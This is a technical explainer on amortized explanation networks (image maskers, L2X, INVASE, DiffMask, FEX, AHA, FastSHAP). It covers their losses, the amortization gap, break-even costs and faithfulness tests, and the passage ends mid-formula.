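# Networks trained to explain other networks (amortized explainers)

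## What is an amortized explainer, and why train one?

An amortized explainer is a neural network that produces explanations of a second neural network. It is trained once, over many inputs, and then produces each new explanation in a single run. Many other methods run a new search for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used the name "amortized explanation methods" for a handful of techniques published between 2017 and 2019. Researchers have since applied the approach to the inner workings of large language models.

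The target model is the network to be explained. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the input, such as a word or a small square of the photograph. Anyone who has the model can print its activations, but people can't understand them as raw numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, starts from this problem.

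Explainers differ in what they return. Some return a mask, which keeps some parts of the input and hides the rest, or a score for each part. The explainer in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) highlighted the bottle caps in a photograph that a classifier had mislabeled as a can opener. Sparse autoencoders return a sparse code, meaning a few active features out of a large learned set. In a model with a planted tendency to add chocolate to recipes, one such feature represented chocolate in recipes. Other explainers return sentences. When a language model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the explainer built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced text suggesting that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit".

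Any of these explanations can look convincing and be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the target model does. The main way to test it is by intervention, which means changing an input or an activation and checking whether the target model's output changes as the explanation predicts. For explanations that score the pixels of an image, the Deletion test blanks out pixels from the highest score downward. If the scores are faithful, the model's confidence in its label should drop sharply early on. The Insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and confidence should rise early.

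Explanations written as sentences need a less direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of the couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted the edit into a change in the activation, and let the model finish the poem. The change took effect in about half of the attempts, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the explanation described something the model uses, though probably not the whole plan, which may be spread over several words or sit mainly at another layer.

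### One search per input, or one network for all

Write f for the target model, x for an input and e for a candidate explanation. A loss L(e; f, x) measures how bad e is as an explanation of what f does with x. For image scores, L could be the Deletion score minus the Insertion score, so that lower is better. The direct way to explain f is to solve a separate problem for each input:

for this x, find the e that minimizes L(e; f, x).

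Trying a new e usually requires running f again on an altered input, and a good search takes many tries. The survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP takes about 27 seconds to explain a single 32-by-32-pixel image. SHAP is a popular method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

The amortized way is to train one network, g, to make the loss small on average:

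find the g that minimizes the average of L(g(x); f, x) over many inputs x.

All the searching now happens during training. Afterward, g turns a new x into an explanation in one pass, usually without running f. "Amortization" here has its ordinary financial meaning of spreading out a cost, as Amos points out in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022).

Training can minimize the average loss directly, as Schinagl and colleagues did with their image explainer. It can also work by imitation, which means running the slow search on a set of inputs and then training g to reproduce the results. Amos notes that imitation avoids computing L during training but requires computing the slow solutions, and that it works poorly when an input has several equally good explanations. It also trains g to minimize its distance from the slow answer, although two outputs at the same distance can have very different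 losses. The answers used for training need not be very good, however. In the experiments of *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), training on noisy answers that took little compute was often more efficient than approximating each explanation separately, especially on large datasets, provided that the noise was unbiased.

The gain in speed is large. In *GRAIL* (2026), a learned explainer for heart recordings replaces a computation that takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat and runs about a thousand times faster. On a small table of data with 13 columns, Chuang and colleagues report 0.99 seconds per explanation for SHAP and 0.00015 seconds for an amortized explainer, which makes it more than 6,000 times faster, but its error was about three times as large (0.007 against 0.0021). The same comparison includes a more efficient per-input method that took 0.014 seconds with no loss of accuracy, so some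 of the speed that people credit to amortization is available without it.

### The amortization gap

A network that has to serve every input will seldom give each one the best possible explanation. The shortfall on a given x is the amortization gap:

gap(x) = L(g(x); f, x) − minₑ L(e; f, x),

where the last term is the smallest loss that any allowed explanation could reach on that x. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the explainer does as well as an unlimited search would have done. The idea comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates complicated probability distributions with simpler ones, and where a single network often picks the approximation for every data point. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the error due to that sharing from the error due to the simple approximations themselves,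 and found that sharing accounted for about half of the total on images of handwritten digits and for some 70 percent or more on harder color photographs.

Training minimizes the explainer's average error, so its error can still be large on unusual inputs even when the average is small. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a classifier had marked as negative. A slow, high-quality method attributed the classification partly to the words "not amazing". The amortized explainer missed those words and wrongly picked out "Better than". Mixing in some extra computation for that review reduced the explainer's error, measured against the slow method, from 0.31 to 0.07.

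Measuring the gap exactly would require the search that amortization is meant to avoid, but any better explanation gives a lower bound on it. Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer for a few more steps on the image in question before it produces an explanation. Three steps raised the average Insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered Deletion from 0.138 to 0.121. With L as Deletion minus Insertion, the average gap was therefore at least 0.054, and more steps still helped a little. Sparse autoencoders have the same kind of gap.

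An amortized explainer can still match or beat some per-input methods, because the methods do not all search the same set of explanations. One method compared in *Learn to Rank* optimizes its scores separately for each image, but only over coarse square patches. It reached the same Insertion score as the unrefined amortized explainer and a worse Deletion score (0.156 against 0.138).

A gap of zero means that no other explanation does better on L, but the explanation may still be unfaithful, because L may be a poor stand-in for faithfulness. Schinagl and colleagues concede that Deletion and Insertion are proxies, sensitive for instance to whether missing pixels are replaced with black, gray or blur. Having a loss is still useful in practice. Amos notes that one can often use it to check each answer as it comes out and send the bad ones to a slower method.

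### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training the explainer takes time C, that the slower method takes s seconds per explanation and that the trained explainer takes a. Then N explanations cost N × s the slow way and C + N × a the amortized way. The two are equal at

N = C / (s − a),

the cost of training divided by the saving per explanation. Below that number, training is a waste of time.

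The explainer in *Learn to Rank* took about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) to train on four graphics processors (GPUs), and it then produces each explanation in 0.016 seconds. Schinagl and colleagues compare it with three slower methods. MDA searches for the best order in which to disturb the patches of an image, TIS removes subsets of patches and measures the output, and ViT-CX scores each patch by its effect on the output. The last column of the table adds the three refinement steps, which increase the time per explanation to 0.547 seconds.

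| Method replaced | Seconds per explanation | Saving in seconds | Break-even | Break-even with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 13.629 | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 1.151 | 14,070 | 26,130 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.844 | 19,190 | 51,760 |

The standard validation set of the ImageNet photo collection has 50,000 images. MDA would need nearly eight days to explain them all, while the amortized explainer would need about 13 minutes after its 4.5 hours of training. For someone who wants to understand only twenty puzzling classifications, MDA is the better choice because it would finish in five minutes.

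The figures use wall-clock time, which favors the explainer a little, because training used four GPUs while the explanation times come from a single GPU of another type. Counting GPU time instead would raise the break-even points roughly fourfold, to about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000. A shorter training run of about two hours cut the break-even points by more than half and slightly reduced quality. Against some methods, the explainer never breaks even. Grad-CAM, which computes its scores from the target model's own gradients, takes 0.014 seconds per image and needs no training. Its Deletion and Insertion scores are much worse, so the case for using the trained explainer over Grad-CAM rests on quality.

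Explainers for language models can take far more resources to set up. Google DeepMind (2024) trained a suite of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models using about 15 percent as much computation as it took to train Gemma 2 9B. For the successor suite, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. A language model that answers questions about activations can require much less computation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, needed 10 GPU-hours for a target model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The formula is harder to apply here because it requires a slower method that yields the same sort of explanation, and no such method is obvious for written answers about activations. In such cases, the main benefit of training an explainer is getting a kind of explanation that was hard to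 get before, rather than saving time.

### Four doubts

Explanations that take little compute are useful only if they are right, and there are reasons to worry that they might be wrong. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data an explainer was trained on and the data people later use it on. Training makes the average loss small on the training data but doesn't guarantee a small loss on the later data. A bigger explainer may not help. In a toy experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), enlarging the encoder of a sparse autoencoder made it nearly perfect on familiar data, but it still failed completely on a new combination of familiar elements.

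Another problem is that the explainer g is no easier to read than f, the network it explains. The image explainer in *Learn to Rank* is built around a "large" vision network and explains a "base" one, the next size down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains. An explainer may also have learned to score well without explaining f. Jethani and colleagues describe one that selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its choice of pixel encoded the digit, so a partner network trained alongside it could name the digit from that pixel 96 percent of the time.

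Target models also change, and g was trained on an earlier version of f. Schinagl and colleagues further trained their classifier on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognized all sunglasses that carried the circle. The old explainer kept highlighting the usual features of sunglasses. The circle began to stand out only when refinement steps used the altered classifier. A full retraining would fix this, but it would mean spending C again and restarting the count toward break-even.

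The last, more philosophical doubt is that an explainer may only move the problem, since people who did not understand f now have to trust g, which they do not understand either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does little to settle this. It rewards text from which a second network can rebuild the activation, with no explicit reward for being faithful, and the resulting explanations sometimes make false claims about the passage that the target model was reading. The rabbit and mouse example suggests a way out that does not depend on understanding g, because the test was whether f changed its rhyme. Whether this works depends largely on whether such checks can cover enough of an explainer's output without taking so much work that the explainer no longer saves any.

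## How does a network learn to select the parts of an input that matter?

Training a masking explainer means repeating the same steps over many inputs. The explainer g reads an input x and proposes a mask m, with one number for each part (a pixel, a patch or a word): 1 to keep the part and 0 to hide it. A filler b, such as gray, blur or a blank, then replaces the hidden parts:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b.

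The target model f runs on x′, and a loss scores the result. A simple version is

L(m; f, x) = −ln f_c(x′) + λ × (number of parts kept),

where f_c(x′) is the probability that f gives to class c, usually the class it chose for the full input. The logarithm is close to zero when the kept parts preserve the prediction, and λ is a price per part. Training changes only g and leaves the weights of f alone.

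Suppose a classifier gives the five-word review "I would not recommend it" a 95 percent probability of being negative. Two candidate masks compare as follows, with invented probabilities and λ = 0.1.

| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | −ln of the probability | Price of words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| not recommend | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

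Adding the second word lowers the total loss substantially, even with the penalty for keeping it. Keeping all five words would give a loss of 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so the pair beats the full review too. But the result depends on λ, and nothing in the target model determines the right value for it. Below about 0.02, the full review has a lower loss than the pair, and above about 2.2, "recommend" alone does, even though it reverses the classification.

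Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the mask changes slightly, but a mask that leaves each word either visible or hidden can't change slightly. Some explainers therefore let a part be partly visible during training, for example 70 percent. Others draw random masks, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The first image maskers

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to produce soft masks for photographs. They distinguished the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The two can differ a lot. In a photograph of seals, part of one face with whiskers was enough for the classifier to be over 90 percent confident, while removing the evidence for "seal" required hiding a much larger area. Their loss asks one mask to do both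 jobs:

L(m) = λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × area − ln f_c(region kept) + λ₃ × f_c(region removed)^λ₄.

Roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighboring mask values, and area is the average mask value. The network can keep any number of pixels, as long as they improve the rest of the objective by more than they add to these penalties.

Hiding part of an image means replacing it with filler, which can itself change the classifier's output. A patch of plain green may look like grass to a classifier and make "giraffe" more likely. The mask's own pattern can also interfere. One faint pattern, almost invisible to people, stopped a classifier from recognizing a tabby cat. Dabkowski and Gal changed the filler at random during training, using a strong blur half of the time and a random color with noise the other half, so that the explainer could not adapt to either. They also found that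 the explainer ignored the class it was supposed to explain and outlined the main object instead. To prevent this, they gave it a wrong class in 30 percent of cases and penalized only the mask's area in those cases, which made an empty mask the best answer.

The same loss can guide a separate search for each image, but that normally takes more than 100 steps and tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the one image. A network that has to serve every image is less able to produce such masks. After training on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, the explainer could process more than 100 images per second. Dabkowski and Gal drew a box around each mask and checked whether it matched the object's true position. For the best of three classifiers, the error rate was 36.7 percent, against 34.3 percent for a network trained specifically to locate objects. That is impressive for a system trained without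 labeled positions, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier relies only on the whiskers, a faithful mask might do badly on this test because it wouldn't cover the whole object.

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to photographs with several objects. Its explainer returns a separate mask for every class in one run. The loss is lower when f classifies the visible part correctly and when its prediction for the rest is as uncertain as possible. The loss also penalizes masks that cover less than a minimum or more than a maximum share of the image.

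### A fixed number of parts, or a flexible one

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, started from information theory instead. Their method, L2X, has the user fix the number of parts, k, and looks for the k parts that are most informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write X_S for the kept parts and Y for a label drawn from the target model's output probabilities. Then

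I(X_S; Y) = E[ln P(Y | X_S)] + constant,

where E is an average over inputs, masks and labels, and the constant does not depend on the mask. P(Y | X_S) is the probability of the label for someone who sees only the kept parts. Computing it would mean averaging the model's output over everything that the hidden parts could have been, which is impractical.

L2X therefore trains a second network, q, to guess the label from the kept parts, with zeros in place of the others. On average, no guess can score better than the true probabilities, so

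E[ln q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[ln P(Y | X_S)],

with equality only when q is exactly right. The left side, plus the constant, is a variational lower bound on the mutual information. L2X trains the explainer and q together to push it up.

There are still far too many possible masks to try. A 400-word review contains more than 10¹⁹ different sets of ten words. Chen and colleagues get around this with a continuous relaxation, a smooth stand-in for a discrete choice. The explainer gives each word i a probability pᵢ. L2X adds random noise Gᵢ, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and computes

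Cᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

When the temperature τ is low (0.1 in L2X), nearly all of the weight in C usually lands on one word, so C behaves much like a random pick. But C changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can flow through it. L2X draws k such vectors and takes the largest value for each word, which gives a soft mask of roughly k words, or fewer if some picks coincide. After training, the explainer stops sampling and returns the k words with the highest scores.

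Chen and colleagues kept ten words of each movie review and blanked out the rest. The original classifier gave 90.8 percent of the reviews the same label as before. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than people who read whole reviews (83.3 percent). This agreement shows that the words convey the sentiment, but not whether the classifier used them. On images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of the 49 patches preserved the label 95.8 percent of the time.

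Fixing k is awkward when inputs differ. With k = 1, no mask can contain "not recommend", and with k = 4, the explanation has to include two words of padding. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, called this a key limitation of earlier methods and let the number vary from one input to the next. Their selector network gives every part its own probability of being kept and then draws a mask of plain zeros and ones. A predictor network sees the kept parts, while a baseline network sees everything. In the notation of Jethani and colleagues, the reward for a mask is

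ln q(y | kept parts) − ln b(y | x) − λ × (number of parts kept),

where q is the predictor and b the baseline. No gradient can pass through a hard zero or one, so INVASE uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. The selector draws masks and shifts its probabilities toward those with high rewards. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which mask is best, but it makes the training signal less noisy, because an input that is hard to classify even in full no longer makes every mask look bad.

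### Explaining the model or explaining the data

L2X and INVASE both train a new predictor on the masked inputs, so the selector can highlight features that the classifier being explained does not use. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that recognizes polar bears only by the snow, because no other class in its data contains snow. A faithful explainer should highlight the snow. But if a new predictor learns the true labels from masked photographs, the bear may be just as useful for prediction, and the selector may highlight the bear instead. The mask would be a reasonable account of which pixels predict the label, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

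The source of the labels therefore matters. Jethani and colleagues note that the labels in this kind of objective can come from either the data or a trained model. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes INVASE as a way to reduce overfitting in predictive models, a goal that concerns the data. L2X takes its labels from the target model f, so its new network is what *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls a surrogate, a model trained to match the original's predictions. This is closer to explaining f, but a surrogate can match f's outputs without using the same evidence. If bears and snow always appear together, a surrogate could reproduce the snow detector's answers by detecting bears. Running f itself on the masked input would expose the mistake. The 90.8 percent for movie reviews is better evidence than the surrogate's own accuracy would be because it came from the original classifier.

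A photograph that is mostly gray is unlike anything in f's training data, so f's output on it may mean little. Training a new predictor on masked inputs avoids this problem. However, the new predictor may not reflect how f behaves, and it can learn to predict the label from the shape of the mask, as with the single-pixel digits.

Stalder and colleagues run the frozen target model f on each masked image but score its output against the image's true labels. When f is wrong about an image, their loss favors a mask that supports the right answer over one that explains the mistake. They assume f makes few mistakes on the training images, so the effect should be small there.

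### Reading the target model's hidden layers

All of these explainers look at the raw input. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) instead gave theirs the target model's activations, to avoid a flaw in per-input search that they call hindsight bias. Suppose a model must decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and the answer is yes. A search for the smallest sufficient input will return a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the model had to count all the 8s and all the 1s before anything could show that one 8 was enough.

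DiffMask attaches a small network to each layer of f. Using only the activations up to that layer, the small network outputs a keep-or-drop decision for each word, and a single drop decision removes the word. Training keeps as few words as possible while holding the change in f's output below a set tolerance, so the number of words kept can vary. A learned vector replaces each dropped word, since a vector of zeros may mean something to a language model. On the digit task, DiffMask dropped nothing when given activations from only the first layer, where f has not yet connected the digits to the question. One layer later, it kept exactly the digits that the question was about.

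De Cao and colleagues also asked a language model where the Broncos had practiced for the Super Bowl, given a passage about two football teams. An exact search kept little more than the answer and dropped even the question. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the rival place names, and it could drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. When De Cao and colleagues optimized a mask for that passage alone, without amortization, the result resembled the search's.

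*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) compares an amortized explainer with masks optimized separately for each graph. Its method, GraphMask, explains networks that pass messages along the links of a graph by predicting, for every link at every layer, whether the message matters. In a toy task, the model had to determine whether a graph had more links of one color than of another, so a correct explanation includes all the links of both colors. The amortized version got an F1 score of 99.4 out of 100 (F1 penalizes both missing and superfluous links). The separately optimized masks scored 41.2, mostly because they left out about three quarters of the relevant links.

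This complicates the idea of the amortization gap. The separate masks achieve a better loss because they preserve the prediction with fewer links, but they are much less faithful. Sharing one network across inputs and denying it access to later layers prevented one kind of solution that scores well on the loss without being faithful. However, the evidence comes from a task built to have a known answer, and real models have no known answer to check against.

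### Letting the target model reward the masks

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, returned to policy gradients but had the target model itself score the masks. Their explainer, FEX, gives every part a probability of being kept, and these probabilities serve as the explanation. The score of a mask is

c(m, x) = f_c(m · x) / K,

where K is the number of parts kept. In the review example, "not recommend" scores 0.90/2 = 0.45, the full review 0.95/5 = 0.19 and "recommend" alone 0.10.

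During training, FEX draws several masks per input (five worked as well as ten) and runs f on each masked version. A second network predicts the typical score for that input, and masks that score higher than predicted become more likely. FEX limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, to keep training stable. It needs only the outputs of f, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. Another term in the loss ties the overall strength of a class's map to the probability f gives that class. Without it, FEX could not separate the evidence for a golden retriever from the evidence for a Siamese cat in the same image.

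Dividing by K penalizes large masks heavily. Since no probability exceeds 1, once a single part makes f more than 50 percent confident, no larger mask can score higher. Pan and colleagues derive their method from an average over all possible masks, weighted by score, which would spread credit across more parts. But FEX maximizes the expected score of the masks it draws, and that objective alone is highest when the explainer always draws the single best mask. The resulting maps cover objects well, so other terms in the loss, and the need for one explainer to handle many images, seem to keep training away from that extreme.

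In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues used FEX to explain an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They trained one version on 50,000 images and another on 1.3 million, which took about five hours on a single GPU. Their Positive test works like Deletion but tracks the classifier's accuracy instead of its confidence. The Negative test removes the least important patches first, so a higher score is better. They ran both tests on 5,000 validation images and measured overlap with hand-drawn object outlines on another 4,276. FastSHAP is a network trained to predict Shapley values, AttLRP traces relevance back through a model's attention layers, and RISE averages many random masks.

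| Explainer | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.481 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.302 |

The large version of FEX scores best in every column, but its lead over AttLRP in overlap is tiny. With equal training data, FEX does better than FastSHAP on the Positive test and worse on the other two measures, which means that much of the large version's advantage comes from its additional training images. Being able to use those images is still an advantage, since Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to train on the full set. FEX explained 1,000 images in 7 seconds, while RISE took 260 seconds. On movie reviews, adding words back in FEX's order of importance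 restored a text classifier's performance faster than using the orders given by RISE, Grad-CAM and AttLRP.

Pan and colleagues stress that FEX, unlike FastSHAP by their account, does not learn from the output of a slower explanation method. Neither did L2X or the network of Dabkowski and Gal. FEX differs from INVASE in that its reward comes directly from f.

### Learning the whole order

A fixed k, a penalty per part and a tolerance are all ways to decide how many parts to select. Schinagl and colleagues avoid this decision by ranking all the parts and training on the whole ranking. They train their explainer, AHA, to directly minimize the Deletion score minus the Insertion score, which together test the ranking at every cutoff.

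Both scores depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient: a small change in the importance values usually leaves the order as it was, and occasionally flips it. AHA replaces sorting with a soft version. With N regions, it sets up N evenly spaced target values, from 1 for the top rank down to 1/N for the last, and compares each region's importance aᵢ with each target pⱼ:

Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)².

The method adds random noise, divides by a temperature, and then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table 30 times, until each row and column sums to about 1. Each entry is then roughly the degree to which region i holds rank j. Adding up each region's entries for the top k ranks gives a soft mask of the k most important regions. The target model f runs on images with those regions removed and on images with only those regions present, and the gradients flow back through f into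 the explainer.

Doing this for every pixel would be too slow and would let the explainer exploit pixel-level quirks of f. AHA therefore ranks the squares of a grid and tests only 16 cutoffs per image. The grid's size varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28, and its position also shifts. A penalty discourages isolated peaks. Training updates only the last part of the explainer and leaves the vision network beneath it fixed.

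Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on the ImageNet training images and tested it on all 50,000 validation images, averaging over black, gray and blurred fillers. The table gives results for the class the target model predicted. The last two columns come from a different test, which dims each pixel according to its importance. They show the average drop in the model's confidence and the share of images for which confidence rose.

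| Method | Insertion minus Deletion | Negative minus Positive | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.523 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.589 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.549 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.505 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.433 | 12.5% | 43.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.244 | 84.3% | 4.4% |

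In a single pass, AHA trails the much slower TIS in all four columns. With refinement, AHA moves ahead in the first two columns but not in the other two. One would expect this pattern from an explainer trained on a test used to evaluate it. AHA's training objective is Insertion minus Deletion, which the Positive and Negative tests resemble closely and the dimming test resembles less.

Schinagl and colleagues checked for this with further measures, and the results were mixed but mostly reassuring. ROAD fills the holes with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, so the shape of a hole reveals less information. On ROAD, AHA scored 0.555 without refinement, ahead of TIS at 0.543 and MDA at 0.498. On MAS, which depends on the size of the importance values as well as their order, MDA was slightly better (0.497 against 0.471). MDA also matched object outlines somewhat better, with an overlap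 of 0.702 against 0.667. AHA seems to have learned something more general than how to score well on Deletion and Insertion, though its lead is smaller on tests it was not trained for.

The method also worked on a convolutional classifier, an older type of vision network. It had a better Deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse Insertion score (0.591 against 0.627). The regions that AHA ranked highest were more necessary than sufficient for the prediction, much like the difference Dabkowski and Gal found with the seals.

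We can't tell from the published Positive and Negative scores whether AHA or FEX is the better explainer, because the two studies used very different images and evaluation procedures. The same method, Grad-CAM, gets a Positive score of 0.554 in Pan and colleagues' tests and 0.335 in those of Schinagl and colleagues.

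## How does a network learn to predict Shapley values?

Shapley values measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, while masks and rankings show only which parts matter most. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 when given neither of two input features, 0.7 when given only the first, 0.6 when given only the second and 0.9 when given both. The first feature raises the output by 0.2 if it is added before the second (from 0.5 to 0.7) and by 0.3 if it is added after (from 0.6 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The second feature raises the output by 0.1 or 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the total change from adding both features.

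In general, write v(S) for the model's output when it sees only the features in the set S, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. It is the only one under which the credits sum to the total, features with identical effects get equal credit, a feature without any effect gets none, and the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits.

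Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the model must run once for every combination of visible and hidden features. There are 2^d combinations for d features, so 12 features need 4,096 runs, and an image cut into 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹.

In practice, people estimate Shapley values by sampling. One method adds features one at a time in random orders. Another, KernelSHAP, runs the model on random subsets of features and fits the scores to the results. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, checked how stable such estimates are by explaining the same 500 restaurant reviews with different random seeds. With 200 samples per review, the word rankings from two KernelSHAP runs had a correlation of only 0.16, and their top-five lists shared about one word. Raising the correlation to 0.63 took 8,000 samples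 and two minutes per review. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues against reporting a single run as the explanation and recommends showing how the scores vary across runs.

### Copying expensive scores

The most direct approach is to train the network on carefully computed Shapley values. Yang and colleagues did this for two BERT classifiers, one that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive and one that judged how two sentences relate logically (the MNLI dataset). They computed reference scores by sampling 25 random orderings per text, which was the most stable method they tried on the reviews but took 184 seconds per review. They then trained a BERT language model, with one extra layer, to predict the scores from the text.

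The table gives each method's rank correlation with the reference scores, and its time per review.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 |
| Amortized explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |
| Reference method, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 |

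The last row is a practical ceiling because it shows how closely separate runs of the reference method agree. The explainer gets fairly close to it on Yelp but not on MNLI. When Yang and colleagues hid the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the classifier's accuracy, the explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000, even on Yelp. They also applied the Yelp explainer to movie reviews, where its correlation with the reference was about 0.50. They advise checking explanations of such unfamiliar data before relying on them.

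Once trained, the explainer returns the same scores every time for a given input, but those scores still depend partly on randomness in training. Explainers trained on the same Yelp data with different seeds had a correlation of 0.76 with one another. When they were trained on random tenths of the data, the correlation was 0.40.

Copying also takes a lot of computing time up front. The explainer already performed well with about 5,000 labeled reviews, but computing those labels at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one GPU. The explainer can't save time over the method it copies unless someone needs more than 5,000 explanations.

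### Learning without any scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train the explainer without computing a single Shapley value beforehand. (Pan and colleagues are wrong that FastSHAP learns from a slower method.) It builds on the same mathematical fact as KernelSHAP: Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. FastSHAP trains its explainer g to minimize

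L(g) = E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} gᵢ(x) )² ],

where ∅ is the empty set and E is an average over inputs x and random subsets S. In words, the scores of the visible features should add up to the change those features cause in the output. The probability of drawing a particular S is proportional to

1 / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The draw therefore favors very small and very large subsets, and it never picks the empty or the full set. Each term in the loss requires only runs of the model on partly hidden inputs, which are cheap.

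The loss alone does not give the right answer. With two features, S is either the first feature or the second, so the best scores are 0.2 and 0.1. They sum to 0.3, which is 0.1 short of the total. FastSHAP's correction divides the shortfall equally among the features:

gᵢ ← gᵢ + (1/d) × [ v(all) − v(∅) − Σⱼ gⱼ ].

That adds 0.05 to each score and gives 0.25 and 0.15, the exact Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the scores are imperfect, the correction brings them closer to the true values. They also prove that a flexible enough explainer, trained with enough data and the correction, would output the exact values when its loss is at its minimum.

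On four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, the original KernelSHAP needed at least 600 model runs to be as accurate as one pass of FastSHAP, and as many as 2,000 on some of the datasets. The best sampling method needed at least 200.

The image experiments had no true Shapley values for comparison, so they used versions of the Deletion and Insertion tests, which track how often a classifier keeps its original label as regions are removed or added. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, removing FastSHAP's top regions gave the lowest average accuracy, 0.42, against 0.52 for Grad-CAM, the next best. When regions were added instead, a version of KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP, 0.86 against 0.78. But FastSHAP explains 1,000 images in about two seconds, while that version of KernelSHAP takes more than seven hours.

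Both methods require some training because both use an auxiliary model to handle hidden regions. Based on the published times, FastSHAP makes up the time spent on its additional training after explaining about 720 images from CIFAR-10, or about 125 from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, adapted the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Blocking attention to a patch hides it without any filler, although the classifier first needs further training on images with missing patches. The explainer, ViT Shapley, is itself a vision transformer that starts from a pretrained model. Covert and colleagues proved that

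average error ≤ √( 2H × (L − L*) ),

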